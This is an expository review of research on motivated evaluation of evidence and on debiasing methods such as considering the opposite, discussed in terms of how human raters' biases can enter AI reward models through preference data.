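# Debiasing interventions against motivated evaluation of evidence

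## How prior beliefs affect judgments of evidence, and why this matters for raters

Motivated evaluation of evidence means judging the quality or credibility of evidence partly by whether one likes its conclusion. For example, an opponent of the death penalty might notice the small sample in a study that concludes executions deter murder, but overlook it if the same study had reached the opposite conclusion. Psychologists have documented this pattern since at least the 1970s and have tested remedies, most of them short, such as asking people to imagine the opposite result, warning them that they will have to justify their judgment, or having them write about their own values for a few minutes.

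Debiasing interventions matter to AI developers because they pay people, here called raters, to judge their systems' answers, many of which cite sources. A rater who marks an answer down because its source reached a conclusion the rater dislikes passes that preference on to the system.

### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

In 1990, the psychologist Ziva Kunda supplied much of the field's vocabulary by distinguishing accuracy goals (the wish to be right) from directional goals (the wish to reach a particular conclusion). *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the research since then, treats the two goals as independent, so a person can have a strong wish to be right and an equally strong wish to reach a certain conclusion. It uses the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal is strong and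 outweighs the accuracy goal. Directional goals need not be political. For example, a coffee drinker who hears of a study linking coffee to ill health has a reason to hope the study is poor.

Such a wish could affect what people remember, what they choose to read, and how they judge what they have read. The review finds the effect on judgment the clearest. Memory and reading habits are hard to interpret because people sometimes seek out or remember the other side's case in order to rebut it. But rating congenial evidence (evidence whose conclusion agrees with what the judge already believes or wants) above equally good uncongenial evidence supports only one interpretation.

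Researchers have two accounts of how people's wishes affect their judgment of evidence. In the first, people accept congenial evidence with little scrutiny and examine uncongenial evidence until they find something wrong with it. In the second, people change the standard they apply. For example, they judge a politician they dislike by how politicians ought to behave, and one they like by how other politicians actually behave. Both can happen at once. In either case, the person usually ends up with a reason that sounds respectable, and Hutmacher and colleagues describe the need for such a reason as one of the limits on the bias. Because people want to think of themselves as objective, they distort evidence most when it is ambiguous.

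Studies conflict on whether cleverer or more careful judges are less prone to motivated reasoning. Some link scientific reasoning ability and open-minded thinking to less of it, others find that able people use their ability to defend what they already think, and some recent work finds no stable differences between individuals on the traits it measured. Selecting better raters is therefore not an obvious substitute for changing how they work.

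### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, ran an experiment that much of this literature builds on. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 whose answers were strong and consistent, 24 in favour and 24 against. Each of these students then read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The studies also used different methods. One compared murder rates in neighbouring states with and without the penalty, and the other compared rates before and after states adopted it. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so neither conclusion always had the better-looking design.

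The online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, a later paper that repeated the experiment, describes the procedure. Each student first read a card that gave only the result of one study, and reported how far it had shifted their views. A second card described the method and gave critics' objections. The student then rated, from −8 to 8, how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was as evidence, wrote a short essay explaining the ratings, and again reported any change of view. The student then repeated these steps for the other study.

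The materials in the appendix, lightly updated from the originals, show how much there was to argue about. In one version, the researchers compare ten pairs of neighbouring states, matched for urbanisation, and find that the death-penalty state has the higher murder rate in eight pairs. Critics object that a different ten pairs might have shown the opposite. The researchers reply with a second set of ten, in which seven comparisons point the same way as the first result. Readers can cite either the objection or the reply, depending on whether they want to dismiss the study or accept it.

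The table gives the mean ratings from 1979 beside those from the replication, which ran online in 2014.

| Mean rating | 1979, proponents (24) | 1979, opponents (24) | 2014, proponents (50) | 2014, opponents (68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| How well conducted: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
| Difference | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.24 | −2.81 |
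| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.00 | −1.54 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.68 |
| Difference | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.10 | −2.22 |

Each side thought the study that agreed with it was better done and more convincing, and all four differences in the 1979 columns were statistically significant. Lord and colleagues called the pattern biased assimilation. (The bias index, half the gap between the two sides' differences, reduces such a table to one number.)

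The two sides disagreed more about one study than the other, which the usual summary of the experiment leaves out. In 1979 their ratings of quality differed by 3.6 points for the study that found deterrence and by only 1.3 for the study that found none. The replication found a similar pattern, with gaps of about 4.6 and 1.5. Nothing in the design explains this difference, but it is a reason not to expect the bias to be equally large for every piece of evidence on a topic.

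Guess and Coppock (2018) recruited participants for *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The table includes the 118 people who saw one study on each side, as the Stanford students had. Nearly four decades after the Stanford study, with a different population and on-screen sliders, the differences between ratings were on average within about half a scale point of the originals.

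### Biased ratings without backlash

The 1979 paper is at least as well known for a second claim, that reading mixed evidence drives opposing camps further apart. By the end of the study, proponents of capital punishment reported having moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. This claim has held up much less well than the first.

One weakness is that the students estimated their own change. According to the appendix, no replication that instead measured attitudes before and after has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that some people who seem to polarise start out neutral and merely arrive at a position. People do move from a moderate view to an extreme one, but infrequently.

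The other, more basic weakness is that every student saw the same mixed pair of studies, so there was no comparison group to show the effect of the evidence. Guess and Coppock added comparison groups by randomly assigning people to one of six combinations of reports: two that found deterrence, two that found the reverse, two that were inconclusive, or one of the three mixed pairs. The article reported 683 participants, which *Errata*, a later list of corrections, changed to 686. Seeing two reports for deterrence rather than two against it raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among proponents and opponents alike.

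Attitudes to the death penalty itself moved less. The same change in evidence shifted proponents by 0.68 points and opponents by 0.23 (the corrected figure), and the estimates behind the opponents' shift were too small to distinguish from zero. Across this experiment and two others, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, though the gun-control effects were mostly tiny. These averages cannot rule out that some individuals move away from unwelcome evidence, but they make it hard to believe that this is the normal response.

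People can rate evidence in a biased way and still move toward it, as both camps in the experiment did. In an invented example, a sceptic puts the chance that the death penalty deters at 20 percent. She reads a study that finds deterrence, thinks it poor, and multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises her estimate to 27 percent. A believer who starts at 80 percent thinks the same study excellent, multiplies the odds by 4, and ends at 94 percent. Both move in the same direction while disagreeing about how good the study was. Despite its name, biased assimilation is a pattern in the ratings and does not show how much of the evidence anyone took in.

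Work by the psychologist Stephanie Anglin and her former students strengthens the case that evidence can change beliefs. HWS News' *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (2025) describes how they replicated and extended a 2019 study of hers with experiments on capital punishment, gun control, and video games and aggression. People shifted their beliefs in response to strong evidence, and in many cases the shift lasted until the next day. Anglin also reasonably criticizes the older design because it is not clear that people who read two contradictory studies should change their minds at all. These experiments concern belief change, though, and do not overturn the 1979 result about ratings.

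For anyone who employs raters, that result matters most, because the developer sees a rater's scores but not her beliefs. If an unwelcome study shifts her beliefs slightly toward its conclusion and she still rates it two out of seven, the system learns from that low score.

### Whether the bias is motivated, and whether it is a mistake

A standing objection to calling any of this motivated is that what people want to be true generally matches what they already believe. A low mark for an uncongenial study could therefore come from a wish or from a prior belief that makes the study's conclusion look improbable. The results of the Stanford experiment are consistent with either explanation. Hutmacher and colleagues point to a more recent attempt to separate the two by Celniker and Ditto (2024), who asked people whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. Participants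 then judged the methods of a fictitious study, some knowing its result and others not. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to the bias. This does not settle the matter, since people may believe a policy works because they favour it, or favour it because they believe it works.

Experiments can't settle whether people should look harder for mistakes in a study that contradicts their beliefs. One view, often stated in terms of Bayesian probability, is that a rational reader should do so to some extent, because if their beliefs rest on good evidence, a study contradicting them probably does contain a mistake. The opposing view is that a method's rigour doesn't depend on its results, so the mark a rater gives it shouldn't either.

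Whether raters should let their prior beliefs affect their judgments probably depends on which part of their work they are doing. A physician who distrusts a paper because it claims that a drug they know to be useless cures cancer is using knowledge the developer is paying for. But that knowledge should not affect the physician's judgment of whether the paper's sample was randomised.

### What a rater is asked to judge

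Suppose a user asks an AI system whether the death penalty reduces murder, and the system writes a few paragraphs, citing a source for each claim. A rater sees the question, the answer and the sources, and either scores the answer or chooses between it and a second answer. The developer uses many such judgments to train a reward model, which predicts which answers raters would prefer, and then trains the system to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

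In a common version the reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and the developer fits those numbers to the raters' recorded choices by assuming that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The formula treats a preference for better evidence the same as a preference for welcome evidence. Suppose two equally good answers differ only in which way their cited study came out, and raters each choose the one whose study supports their own view 70 percent of the time. If the raters are evenly split on the issue, their biases cancel out and show up only as frequent disagreement. If 80 percent of them are on one side, the answer that suits the majority wins 62 percent of the comparisons, and the fitted model gives it a lead of about 0.49 even though it is no better. Adding raters from the same pool would make that estimate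 more precise without removing the bias. Changing the topic may not help much either, because a political identity can affect judgments on guns, climate and capital punishment.

These percentages are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. The experiments above did not involve cited AI answers, and the size of the bias among working raters would have to be measured separately. Still, the 2014 participants did work similar to rating: they were paid for small online tasks in which they read summaries of research and entered a number.

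Judging a cited answer involves two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the passage supports the claim. If the answer says that the death-penalty state had the higher murder rate in eight of ten pairs of states, the rater can open the source and count. A second rater can repeat the check, and even someone who thinks the study is worthless can agree that it reports this result. Motivation can still affect this judgment, mostly through how raters interpret wording. A rater who dislikes a claim can read more strictly and decide that a study that "suggests" an effect doesn't support a sentence saying that it "shows" one.

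The other question is whether the source deserves belief. A rater has to decide whether ten pairs of states are enough, whether matching them on urbanisation deals with the other ways in which they differ, and whether the second set of ten answers the critics. Reasonable people weigh these things differently, there is no agreed scale for adding them up, and prior knowledge has a legitimate part in the answer, so a rater's wishes can affect the judgment unnoticed. The developer also has no answer key, so a biased score looks like any other opinion. The Stanford students were answering this question when they rated the two studies, and the experimental research on interventions is mostly relevant to it.

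An intervention could act at several points between the source and the score:

- the motive, meaning how much the rater wants one conclusion to be true and how much she wants to be right
- her attention, since she may not be thinking about the quality of the evidence at all when she enters a score
- the search for flaws, which can stop early for a congenial study and go on much longer for an uncongenial one
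- the standard applied, as when ten pairs of states seem plenty for one result and far too few for the other
- the reported rating, which may differ from her private opinion, particularly if she expects somebody to ask for her reasons

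## How a reduction in bias is measured

To test whether an instruction makes people fairer, researchers give it to a randomly chosen group but not to a control group, then compare how biased the two groups' ratings are. They need a numerical measure of bias and a way to tell whether a lower score is an improvement.

### The bias index

Call the study that finds deterrence the pro study and the study that finds none the con study. Let *P* stand for the mean rating that proponents of the death penalty give, and *O* for the mean rating that opponents give. The bias index is

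$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(P_{\text{pro}} - P_{\text{con}}) - (O_{\text{pro}} - O_{\text{con}})\right]$$

In the 1979 quality ratings, the difference between the two studies was 3.1 points for proponents and −1.8 for opponents, so *B* = ½[3.1 − (−1.8)] = 2.45. On average across the two sides, the students rated the congenial study about two and a half points above the uncongenial one, on a scale that spans 16 points. For the 2014 replication, *B* = ½[3.24 − (−2.81)] = 3.03.

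The subtraction removes two things that are not bias. If the pro study really is better, both sides should rate it higher, and that shared margin cancels out. If one side rates all research generously, both of its ratings go up, and that cancels out too. But the index doesn't show which study the two sides disagree about more. The Stanford students disagreed much more about the pro study than about the con study, but *B* would have been the same if the two sides had been 2.45 points apart on each.

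The effect of an intervention is the bias index *B* in the control group minus *B* in the treated group. If *B* is 2.45 in the control group and 1.45 in the treated group, the intervention has removed one point of bias.

Every such figure has sampling error. The appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* gives standard errors of 0.40 to 0.55 for the replication's results. If those apply to the four mean ratings, and the means are independent, *B* has a standard error of about half a point. In that case, the true value could easily be anywhere from 2 to 4, and the apparent rise since 1979 is weak evidence of a real increase.

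### Effect sizes and sample sizes

Experiments use different scales, so researchers often convert a difference between two groups into Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If the standard deviation is 4 points, an intervention that moves the average by 1 point has a *d* of 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

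Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 experiments in which liberals and conservatives judged closely matched information that either suited their politics or did not. The average bias was a correlation of 0.245, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.5, and was nearly the same for liberals and conservatives. In a between-subjects design, where each person judges either the congenial or the uncongenial version, a researcher needs about 63 people in each of the two groups, or cells, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias of that size (80 percent "power").

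Detecting that an intervention has halved the bias is far more expensive. Let δ be the bias, σ the standard deviation, *n* the number per cell that was enough to detect the bias, and *m* the number per cell needed to detect its halving. The bias is a difference between two means, with a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). The intervention's effect is a difference between two such differences, so it involves four means and has a standard error of σ√(4/*m*). For equal power, each effect must be the same number of standard errors from zero:

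$$\frac{\delta/2}{\sigma\sqrt{4/m}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 8n$$

$$\text{total: } 4m = 32n \text{ people, against } 2n \text{ before, or 16 times as many}$$

For a bias of 0.5, that requires about 500 people per cell, or 2,000 in all, whereas 126 were enough to show that the bias existed.

The sample size needed depends heavily on how much of the bias the intervention removes. In a 2014 post on the blog Data Colada, the psychologist Uri Simonsohn calculated that a study needs twice as many people per cell if a second factor removes an effect entirely, and four times as many if it removes 70 percent. The multiple is 2/*f*², where *f* is the fraction removed, so an intervention that removes a quarter of the bias needs 32 times as many people per cell.

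The statistician Andrew Gelman also arrives at sixteen in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), but for a different case. He compares an effect averaged over two groups with a difference between the groups that is half that size, for example when a treatment has an effect of 25 points in one group and 15 in the other. His warning about small studies still applies here. In his example, a study with 80 percent power for the average effect has only 10 percent power for the difference, and when it finds a significant difference, the estimate is on average more than three times the true difference.

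If an intervention halves the bias, an experiment with the cell size that gave 80 percent power to detect the bias itself has about a 17 percent chance of detecting the reduction. When the result is significant, the estimated reduction will on average be two and a half times the true one, which is more than the whole original bias. A small experiment reporting that a short exercise eliminated bias is therefore roughly what we would expect if the exercise had only halved it and the result happened to reach significance. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) cite some evidence that claims of this kind, in which one factor changes the effect of another, replicate less often than simpler ones.

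Researchers need fewer people if each person rates both studies, as the Stanford students did. Subtracting a person's uncongenial rating from her congenial one cancels out her general severity. If the correlation between a person's two ratings is ρ, the number of people needed falls to (1 − ρ)/2 of the between-subjects total. With a correlation of 0.5, the total falls from 2,000 to 500. That is still about sixteen times the number needed to detect the bias itself, which falls to about 32.

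The death-penalty materials also make a reduction easier to detect because they produce an unusually large bias. Even so, if the index has a standard error of half a point, a study comparing two groups the size of the 2014 replication's would detect a halving of the bias only a little more than half the time.

A researcher can also measure each person's bias both before and after the intervention. Simonsohn discusses when such within-subject comparisons help and when they hurt in a later Data Colada post. Subtracting the earlier score adds its random error, so the subtraction improves precision only if the two scores have a correlation above 0.5. People can't forget an instruction, so the untreated ratings have to come first, and the researcher needs a control group to separate the effect of the instruction from practice and boredom. Participants who see two opposite studies, then an instruction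 about fairness, then two more studies can probably guess what the experiment is about.

### Whether a positive index shows a mistake

The most serious objection to the whole approach comes from the Bayesian view that well-founded beliefs justify some doubt about contrary studies. If that is right, *B* could be above zero even among people who reason correctly.

A made-up case shows how large the gap can be. Suppose half of all studies on a question are sound and half are flawed. Sound studies reach the true answer 90 percent of the time, and flawed ones 50 percent of the time. A reader is 90 percent sure, for good reasons, that the death penalty doesn't deter. Before she sees a study's result, she gives it a 50 percent chance of being sound. By Bayes' theorem, her estimate should rise to 62 percent if the study finds no deterrence and fall to 26 percent if it finds deterrence. For a reader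 who is 90 percent sure of the opposite, the two figures are reversed. On this percentage scale their bias index is 36 points, though neither has reasoned incorrectly.

Druckman and McGrath (2019) make a similar point about real data in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*. They argue that the evidence fits two explanations equally well. People may reject what they don't want to hear, or they may want to be accurate but differ in what they find credible.

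In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto, Clark and colleagues defend the meta-analysis against this objection from the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost. They argue that Bayes' theorem requires people's beliefs after reading a study to depend partly on their earlier beliefs, but doesn't require them to use those earlier beliefs to decide how much weight the study deserves. A person who judged evidence only by its fit with existing beliefs could never be corrected. They therefore excluded experiments that measured only general attitudes and kept those in which people evaluated specific information.

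The made-up case supports part of this reply. A finding of deterrence has a 70 percent chance of appearing if the penalty deters and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't, whoever is reading. Both readers should therefore multiply their odds on deterrence by 7/3, or about 2.3, even if they disagree about whether the study is sound. If the sceptic marks the study down to 26 percent and then multiplies her odds by only 1.5 because the study looks weak, she has counted her prior belief twice. Different prior beliefs can therefore justify different ratings of how well a study was conducted more easily than different ratings of how strong its evidence is.

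Ditto and colleagues also reply that the studies were matched, so people judged almost identical information with only its political implication changed. Matching rules out the possibility that the uncongenial study really was worse, but prior beliefs could still explain the result, since the two Bayesian readers would disagree in the same way about identical methods. Ditto and colleagues have a stronger case with judgments that a general belief can hardly inform. In one experiment they cite, people accepted an ambiguous mark on a ballot as a valid vote if it favoured their own candidate and rejected the same mark if it favoured the opponent, although expecting their candidate to win gave them little reason to judge the mark differently.

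In *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, Celniker (2022) used the comparison described earlier, between people who know a study's result when they judge its methods and people who don't, in four experiments with 4,010 participants. The ratings made without the result estimate what people with the same politics think of the methods alone, a baseline that matched studies lack. Participants who already knew the results departed from that baseline mainly by rating unwelcome studies lower, and much less by rating welcome ones higher. This shows that knowing the result changed the ratings, but it is still open to dispute whether it should have, because a Bayesian would say that a surprising result is itself information about the methods.

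Researchers can also measure bias with questions that have a known correct answer. Guay and Johnston (2022) gave people the figures from a study and asked what they showed. To read one table correctly, people had to see that 107 out of 128 (84 percent) is a larger share than 223 out of 298 (75 percent), even though 223 is the larger number. The correct answer didn't depend on political beliefs, yet people were more likely to give it when it fit their political views. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023), in *A Replication of Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, reran the analysis on the original data, varied the statistical controls, and got much the same results.

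Even this doesn't completely remove the influence of prior beliefs, since someone who can't work out the percentages may sensibly guess the answer she already thinks is true. A bigger limitation is that reading a table correctly is a small part of judging a study. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that when people rate the strength of evidence on a numerical scale, it may be impossible to say which number is correct.

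Random assignment solves part of this problem. The treated and control groups start with similar beliefs on average, so a difference in *B* between them is due to the intervention, whatever mix of wishes and reasonable doubts produced *B*. But if part of *B* was reasonable, an intervention that brings *B* to zero has also made people ignore something they knew.

### What else can lower the index

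An instruction may make people harsher without making them less biased. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 7 a control group gives congenial studies 6 and uncongenial ones 3. If the treated group takes one point off everything, its ratings are 5 and 2, and the gap is still 3. A researcher who looked only at the congenial ratings might mistake the fall for debiasing, but the index *B* would correctly show no change. If the treated group instead tries to take off three points, the uncongenial rating can't fall below 1, so the ratings become 3 and 1. The gap shrinks to 2 although nobody has become more even-handed. The gap also shrinks if people become more cautious and move every rating halfway towards the midpoint of 4. They then give 5 and 3.5, and the index halves. A report should therefore include the mean ratings and their spread as well as *B*.

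Misinformation research separates these possibilities using signal-detection theory, a method for analysing how people tell signals from noise. It estimates how well people distinguish true items from false ones, how readily they accept items in general, and how much they favour congenial ones. Hutmacher and colleagues doubt that the method transfers directly to ratings of evidence, but the same separation is worth attempting. Participants would need to rate studies that differ in quality as well as in conclusion.

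Participants may also give the answers they think the experimenter wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Many debiasing instructions nearly reveal the hypothesis. A participant who is told to judge both sides' evidence fairly, and is then shown two studies with opposite findings, can give them similar ratings without having changed her mind about either.

Asking people whether they felt pressure to answer a certain way is a weak check. Ditto and colleagues asked 401 online workers whether four patterns of judgment, including rating a study's methods higher when it suits one's politics, showed bias. When also asked about pressure, about 92 percent said they had given their own view, but someone eager to please might say that anyway. A better test is whether the effect appears on a less obvious measure, such as the flaws people list, or lasts into a later task with no instruction.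 An employer of raters may care less than a psychologist about private opinions, since only the scores enter the training data. But raters may still stop complying once the reminder is gone, or overcorrect by giving weak studies higher scores because the findings are unwelcome.

Finally, people can become less biased without becoming more accurate. Suppose experts agree that the pro study deserves 6 out of 7 and the con study 2.

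| Rating | Deserved | Control, proponents | Control, opponents | Treated, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro study | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Con study | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

In the control group *B* is ½[(6 − 2) − (4 − 4)] = 2, and ratings differ from the deserved ones by 1 point on average. In the treated group *B* is zero, but the average error is 2 points. The proponents had the right ratings, perhaps only because the better study happened to agree with them, and the instruction led them to stop recognizing a real difference in quality. Ditto and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which liberals are biased towards a true belief because they accept weak and strong studies alike as long as they support the reality of climate change.

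## Asking people to consider the opposite

Five years after the death-penalty experiment, Lord and Lepper, who had both worked on it, proposed a remedy with Preston in *Considering the opposite* (1984). They traced several errors of judgment to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, a habit Francis Bacon had noticed centuries earlier. If that is the cause, urging people to be fair shouldn't help much, because they can try hard to be fair without ever imagining the study with a different result. Asking them to imagine that result should help more.

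### The two experiments of 1984

Lord and colleagues recruited 150 participants for two experiments. In the first, proponents and opponents of capital punishment judged new evidence on the issue, as the Stanford students had in 1979. Some received no extra instruction. The researchers told others to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and told the rest to ask themselves whether they would have given each study the same rating if it had produced the opposite result. This question reduced biased assimilation more than the instruction to be unbiased did.

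The second experiment was about how people test an impression of someone's personality. A person who wants to know whether a stranger is an extravert tends to ask questions like how she would liven up a party, which make almost anyone sound extraverted. Keeping in mind that the stranger may be an introvert gives the questioner a reason to ask something that introverts and extraverts would answer differently. As in the first experiment, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than trying to be fair did. Across the two experiments, the researchers prompted people to consider the opposite both with explicit instructions and with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

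The comparison with a request for fairness is the best feature of the design because it addresses demand effects. Participants told to be unbiased know what the experimenter hopes to see, so if they were only trying to please, that instruction should have worked at least as well as the reversal question. But the reversal question also shows participants how to please, since it implies that a method deserves the same rating whichever result it produces. A desire to please is therefore unlikely to explain the result on its own, though the design can't rule out that participants complied because the question showed them how.

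The sample was also small. Even if all 150 people had taken part in the first experiment, dividing them among three conditions and two sides would have left only 25 in each combination. If their ratings varied as much as those in the 2014 replication of the death-penalty experiment, the bias index in each condition would have a standard error of about 0.77. For the difference between two conditions, the standard error would be

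$$\sqrt{2} \times 0.77 \approx 1.1 \text{ points}$$

An experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. Here that is three points, which is more than the whole bias of 2.45 points in 1979. So either the reversal question had a very large effect, these participants' ratings varied less than assumed, or the researchers were lucky to detect an effect. If they were lucky, the effect they found is probably larger than the true one.

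### Judging one study twice

For example, a supporter of the death penalty reads the version of the study in which the death-penalty state has the higher murder rate in eight of ten pairs of neighbouring states. She agrees with the critics that a different ten pairs might have shown the opposite, and she is about to rate the study −3 on the scale from −8 to 8.

To answer the reversal question, she has to separate the study's method from its result. The method is the ten pairs, the matching on urbanisation, and the second set of ten pairs that the researchers added in reply to the critics. She keeps all of that and changes only the finding, so that the death-penalty state now has the *lower* murder rate in eight of the first ten pairs and seven of the second ten. Then she rates this imaginary study. Suppose she realises that the second set of pairs would have reassured her and that she would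 have given the study +2. Nothing in the method explains the five-point gap between this rating and her original one.

She still has to decide what to do about the gap. The critics' objection applies equally to both versions, so she could take it seriously in both and keep her −3, or decide that the second set of pairs answers it and raise her rating to +2. The exercise exposes an inconsistency without showing which rating is right. Settling on a number in the middle would make her more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. She should also repeat the exercise for the study that agrees with her, asking what objections she would have raised if it had come out the other way.

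To answer the reversal question, people must predict how they would have rated the same study with the opposite result, and they may predict badly. Someone who is sure of their own fairness can quickly answer "yes, I would have given it the same mark". Another person may admit that their rating would have changed and defend the change, on the Bayesian ground that a surprising result is itself a reason to suspect the method. The exercise rests on the assumption that this defence is wrong, at least when the rating is supposed to describe the method alone.

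### Why a request for fairness may achieve little

The supporter who was about to give −3 had a respectable reason, the objection about the ten pairs. Telling her to be objective gives her no new information and no new task. She can look at the study again, find that the objection still applies, and conclude that −3 was already the objective rating.

People also tend to think such requests are meant for others. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe a blind spot in which people see others as more susceptible than themselves to a range of biases. A rater who thinks of bias mainly as her opponents' problem can sincerely accept an instruction to be fair without changing how she rates.

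This explanation fits the 1984 results, but *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of debiasing methods, describes two other possible reasons why considering the opposite works. People with two conflicting possibilities in mind may split the difference between them. Or thinking of alternatives may make them less certain, so they move toward the middle of the scale. Either would lower the bias index without anyone looking at the study more carefully, and only a test with both strong and weak studies could distinguish these effects from real improvement.

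### The replication record for judgments of evidence

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the first 1984 experiment, or a registered report of it, meaning a study whose plan a journal accepts before the researchers collect data. This includes the years 2020 to 2026, when psychologists repeated many other classic experiments. Guess and Coppock closely repeated the 1979 experiment, but that experiment measured the bias and included no instruction for reducing it.

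This gap is strange because a replication would be cheap. The death-penalty materials are available and still produce a large bias online. If ratings varied as much as they did in 2014, a study with about 100 proponents and 100 opponents in each condition would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in bias from 3 points to 1.5. Including all three of the 1984 conditions would require about 600 people.

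The closest conceptual replication tested how people search for evidence. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes an experiment by Wolfe and Britt, who gave some participants explicit guidelines to look for evidence both for and against a hypothesis. Myside bias, a tendency to favour one's own side of a question, appeared in 50 percent of the control group and 27.5 percent of those given the guidelines. Converting the odds gives a *d* of roughly 0.5, a medium effect. But people can collect evidence from both sides and still underrate the evidence they dislike, so this result doesn't show that the reversal question works on ratings.

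### Anchoring, overconfidence and retracted claims

Researchers have tested considering the opposite more often on other kinds of judgment, and much of its reputation comes from those studies. Some of them examined anchoring, the tendency for a number people have just seen to pull their own estimate towards it. For example, a high asking price for a used car makes buyers think of reasons why it might be worth that much, and those reasons raise their estimate of its value. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer had experts list arguments against an anchor and found that this reduced its effect.

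More recent results are weaker. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, participants rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Those who considered the opposite rated the supplier 5.75 for cost, compared with 6.21 among those who didn't (*d* = 0.33), and put their chance of using it again at 68 percent, compared with 74 percent (*d* = 0.31). The two groups' ratings of its service hardly differed. The paper reports both differences as significant, but the test statistics, 1.95 and 1.77, fall just short of the usual threshold for a two-sided test.

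*Reasons for Confidence* reports the classic experiments on overconfidence. Participants answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and said how likely they were to be right. Some first had to list every reason for and against each answer and rate how strong each reason was. The researchers expected this to reduce overconfidence because people would otherwise use the evidence selectively. In a follow-up, writing a reason against the chosen answer improved people's confidence judgments, while writing a reason for it did not. Since both groups had to stop and think, this suggests that the opposing content produced the improvement.

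The 1984 personality experiment also has a recent counterpart. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see three numbers that fit a hidden rule and try to discover the rule by proposing other triples. They usually propose triples that fit their first guess, which can't show them that the guess is too narrow. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025) had some participants list the properties of the starting triple, name the opposite of each, and use these opposites in their tests. This nearly doubled the success rate. Participants have no reason to prefer one rule over another, so the benefit can't come from reducing the influence of what they want to be true.

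Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, compared writing one's own counterarguments with reading someone else's. They gave 366 people an invented study reporting that risk-taking firefighters do better at their jobs, then told them it was invented. Most still believed its conclusion to some degree. One explanation is that people think of reasons why a claim would be true, and still believe those reasons after learning that the original evidence was false.

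The analysis covered the 251 people whose opinions stayed biased after the retraction. The researchers asked some of these people to write at least three arguments for the opposite claim, and gave others three such arguments to read and think about. A third group learned about the bias, and a control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The table gives average opinions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means no relationship between risk-taking and success.

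| Group | At the start | After the false study | After the retraction | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote counterarguments (61) | 4.01 | 5.70 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Read counterarguments (60) | 3.99 | 5.60 | 5.40 | 3.87 |
| Learned about the bias (65) | 3.97 | 5.83 | 5.32 | 4.73 |
| Control (65) | 4.06 | 5.55 | 5.27 | 5.25 |

At the end, the control group's average opinion was still 1.19 points above where it started. Writing counterarguments removed about a third of that shift (*d* = 0.43), while reading them removed all of it (*d* = 1.36). Some of the improvement may have come from a reminder that the study was invented, which all three interventions included but the control group did not get.

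It is also unclear whether the people who read counterarguments had become less biased or had just heard a good case for the other side. The two are hard to distinguish in this experiment, because persuasion would also push opinions back towards where they started. The difference matters when someone rates a real study, because a list of counterarguments gives her reasons to reject a conclusion that might be correct. The reversal question only checks whether she has applied the same standard to both results, without arguing against the conclusion.

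### Which alternative, and how many reasons

The alternative doesn't have to be the exact opposite. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) ran three experiments in which people explained how an event might turn out and then estimated the likelihood of different outcomes. Explaining a single outcome made it seem more likely. Explaining a second outcome as well reduced this effect as long as the second outcome was plausible, even if it wasn't the opposite of the first. This was apparently because people then thought of further possibilities themselves.

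This suggests that the supporter of the death penalty could imagine the ten pairs of states splitting five and five, and ask whether she would then have complained about the sample. This question may be more natural for the many studies whose results have no clear opposite, such as a survey that finds a policy works in cities but not in the countryside. But Hirt and Markman measured predictions, and nobody seems to have compared how the two versions of the question affect ratings of evidence.

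Asking people for too many opposing reasons can strengthen the bias. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was predictable once one knows what happened. The usual remedy is to have people think of ways things could have gone differently. People who had to list ten such ways found this difficult, and they saw the actual outcome as more inevitable than people who had to list only two. They seem to have taken the difficulty as evidence that there were few alternatives.

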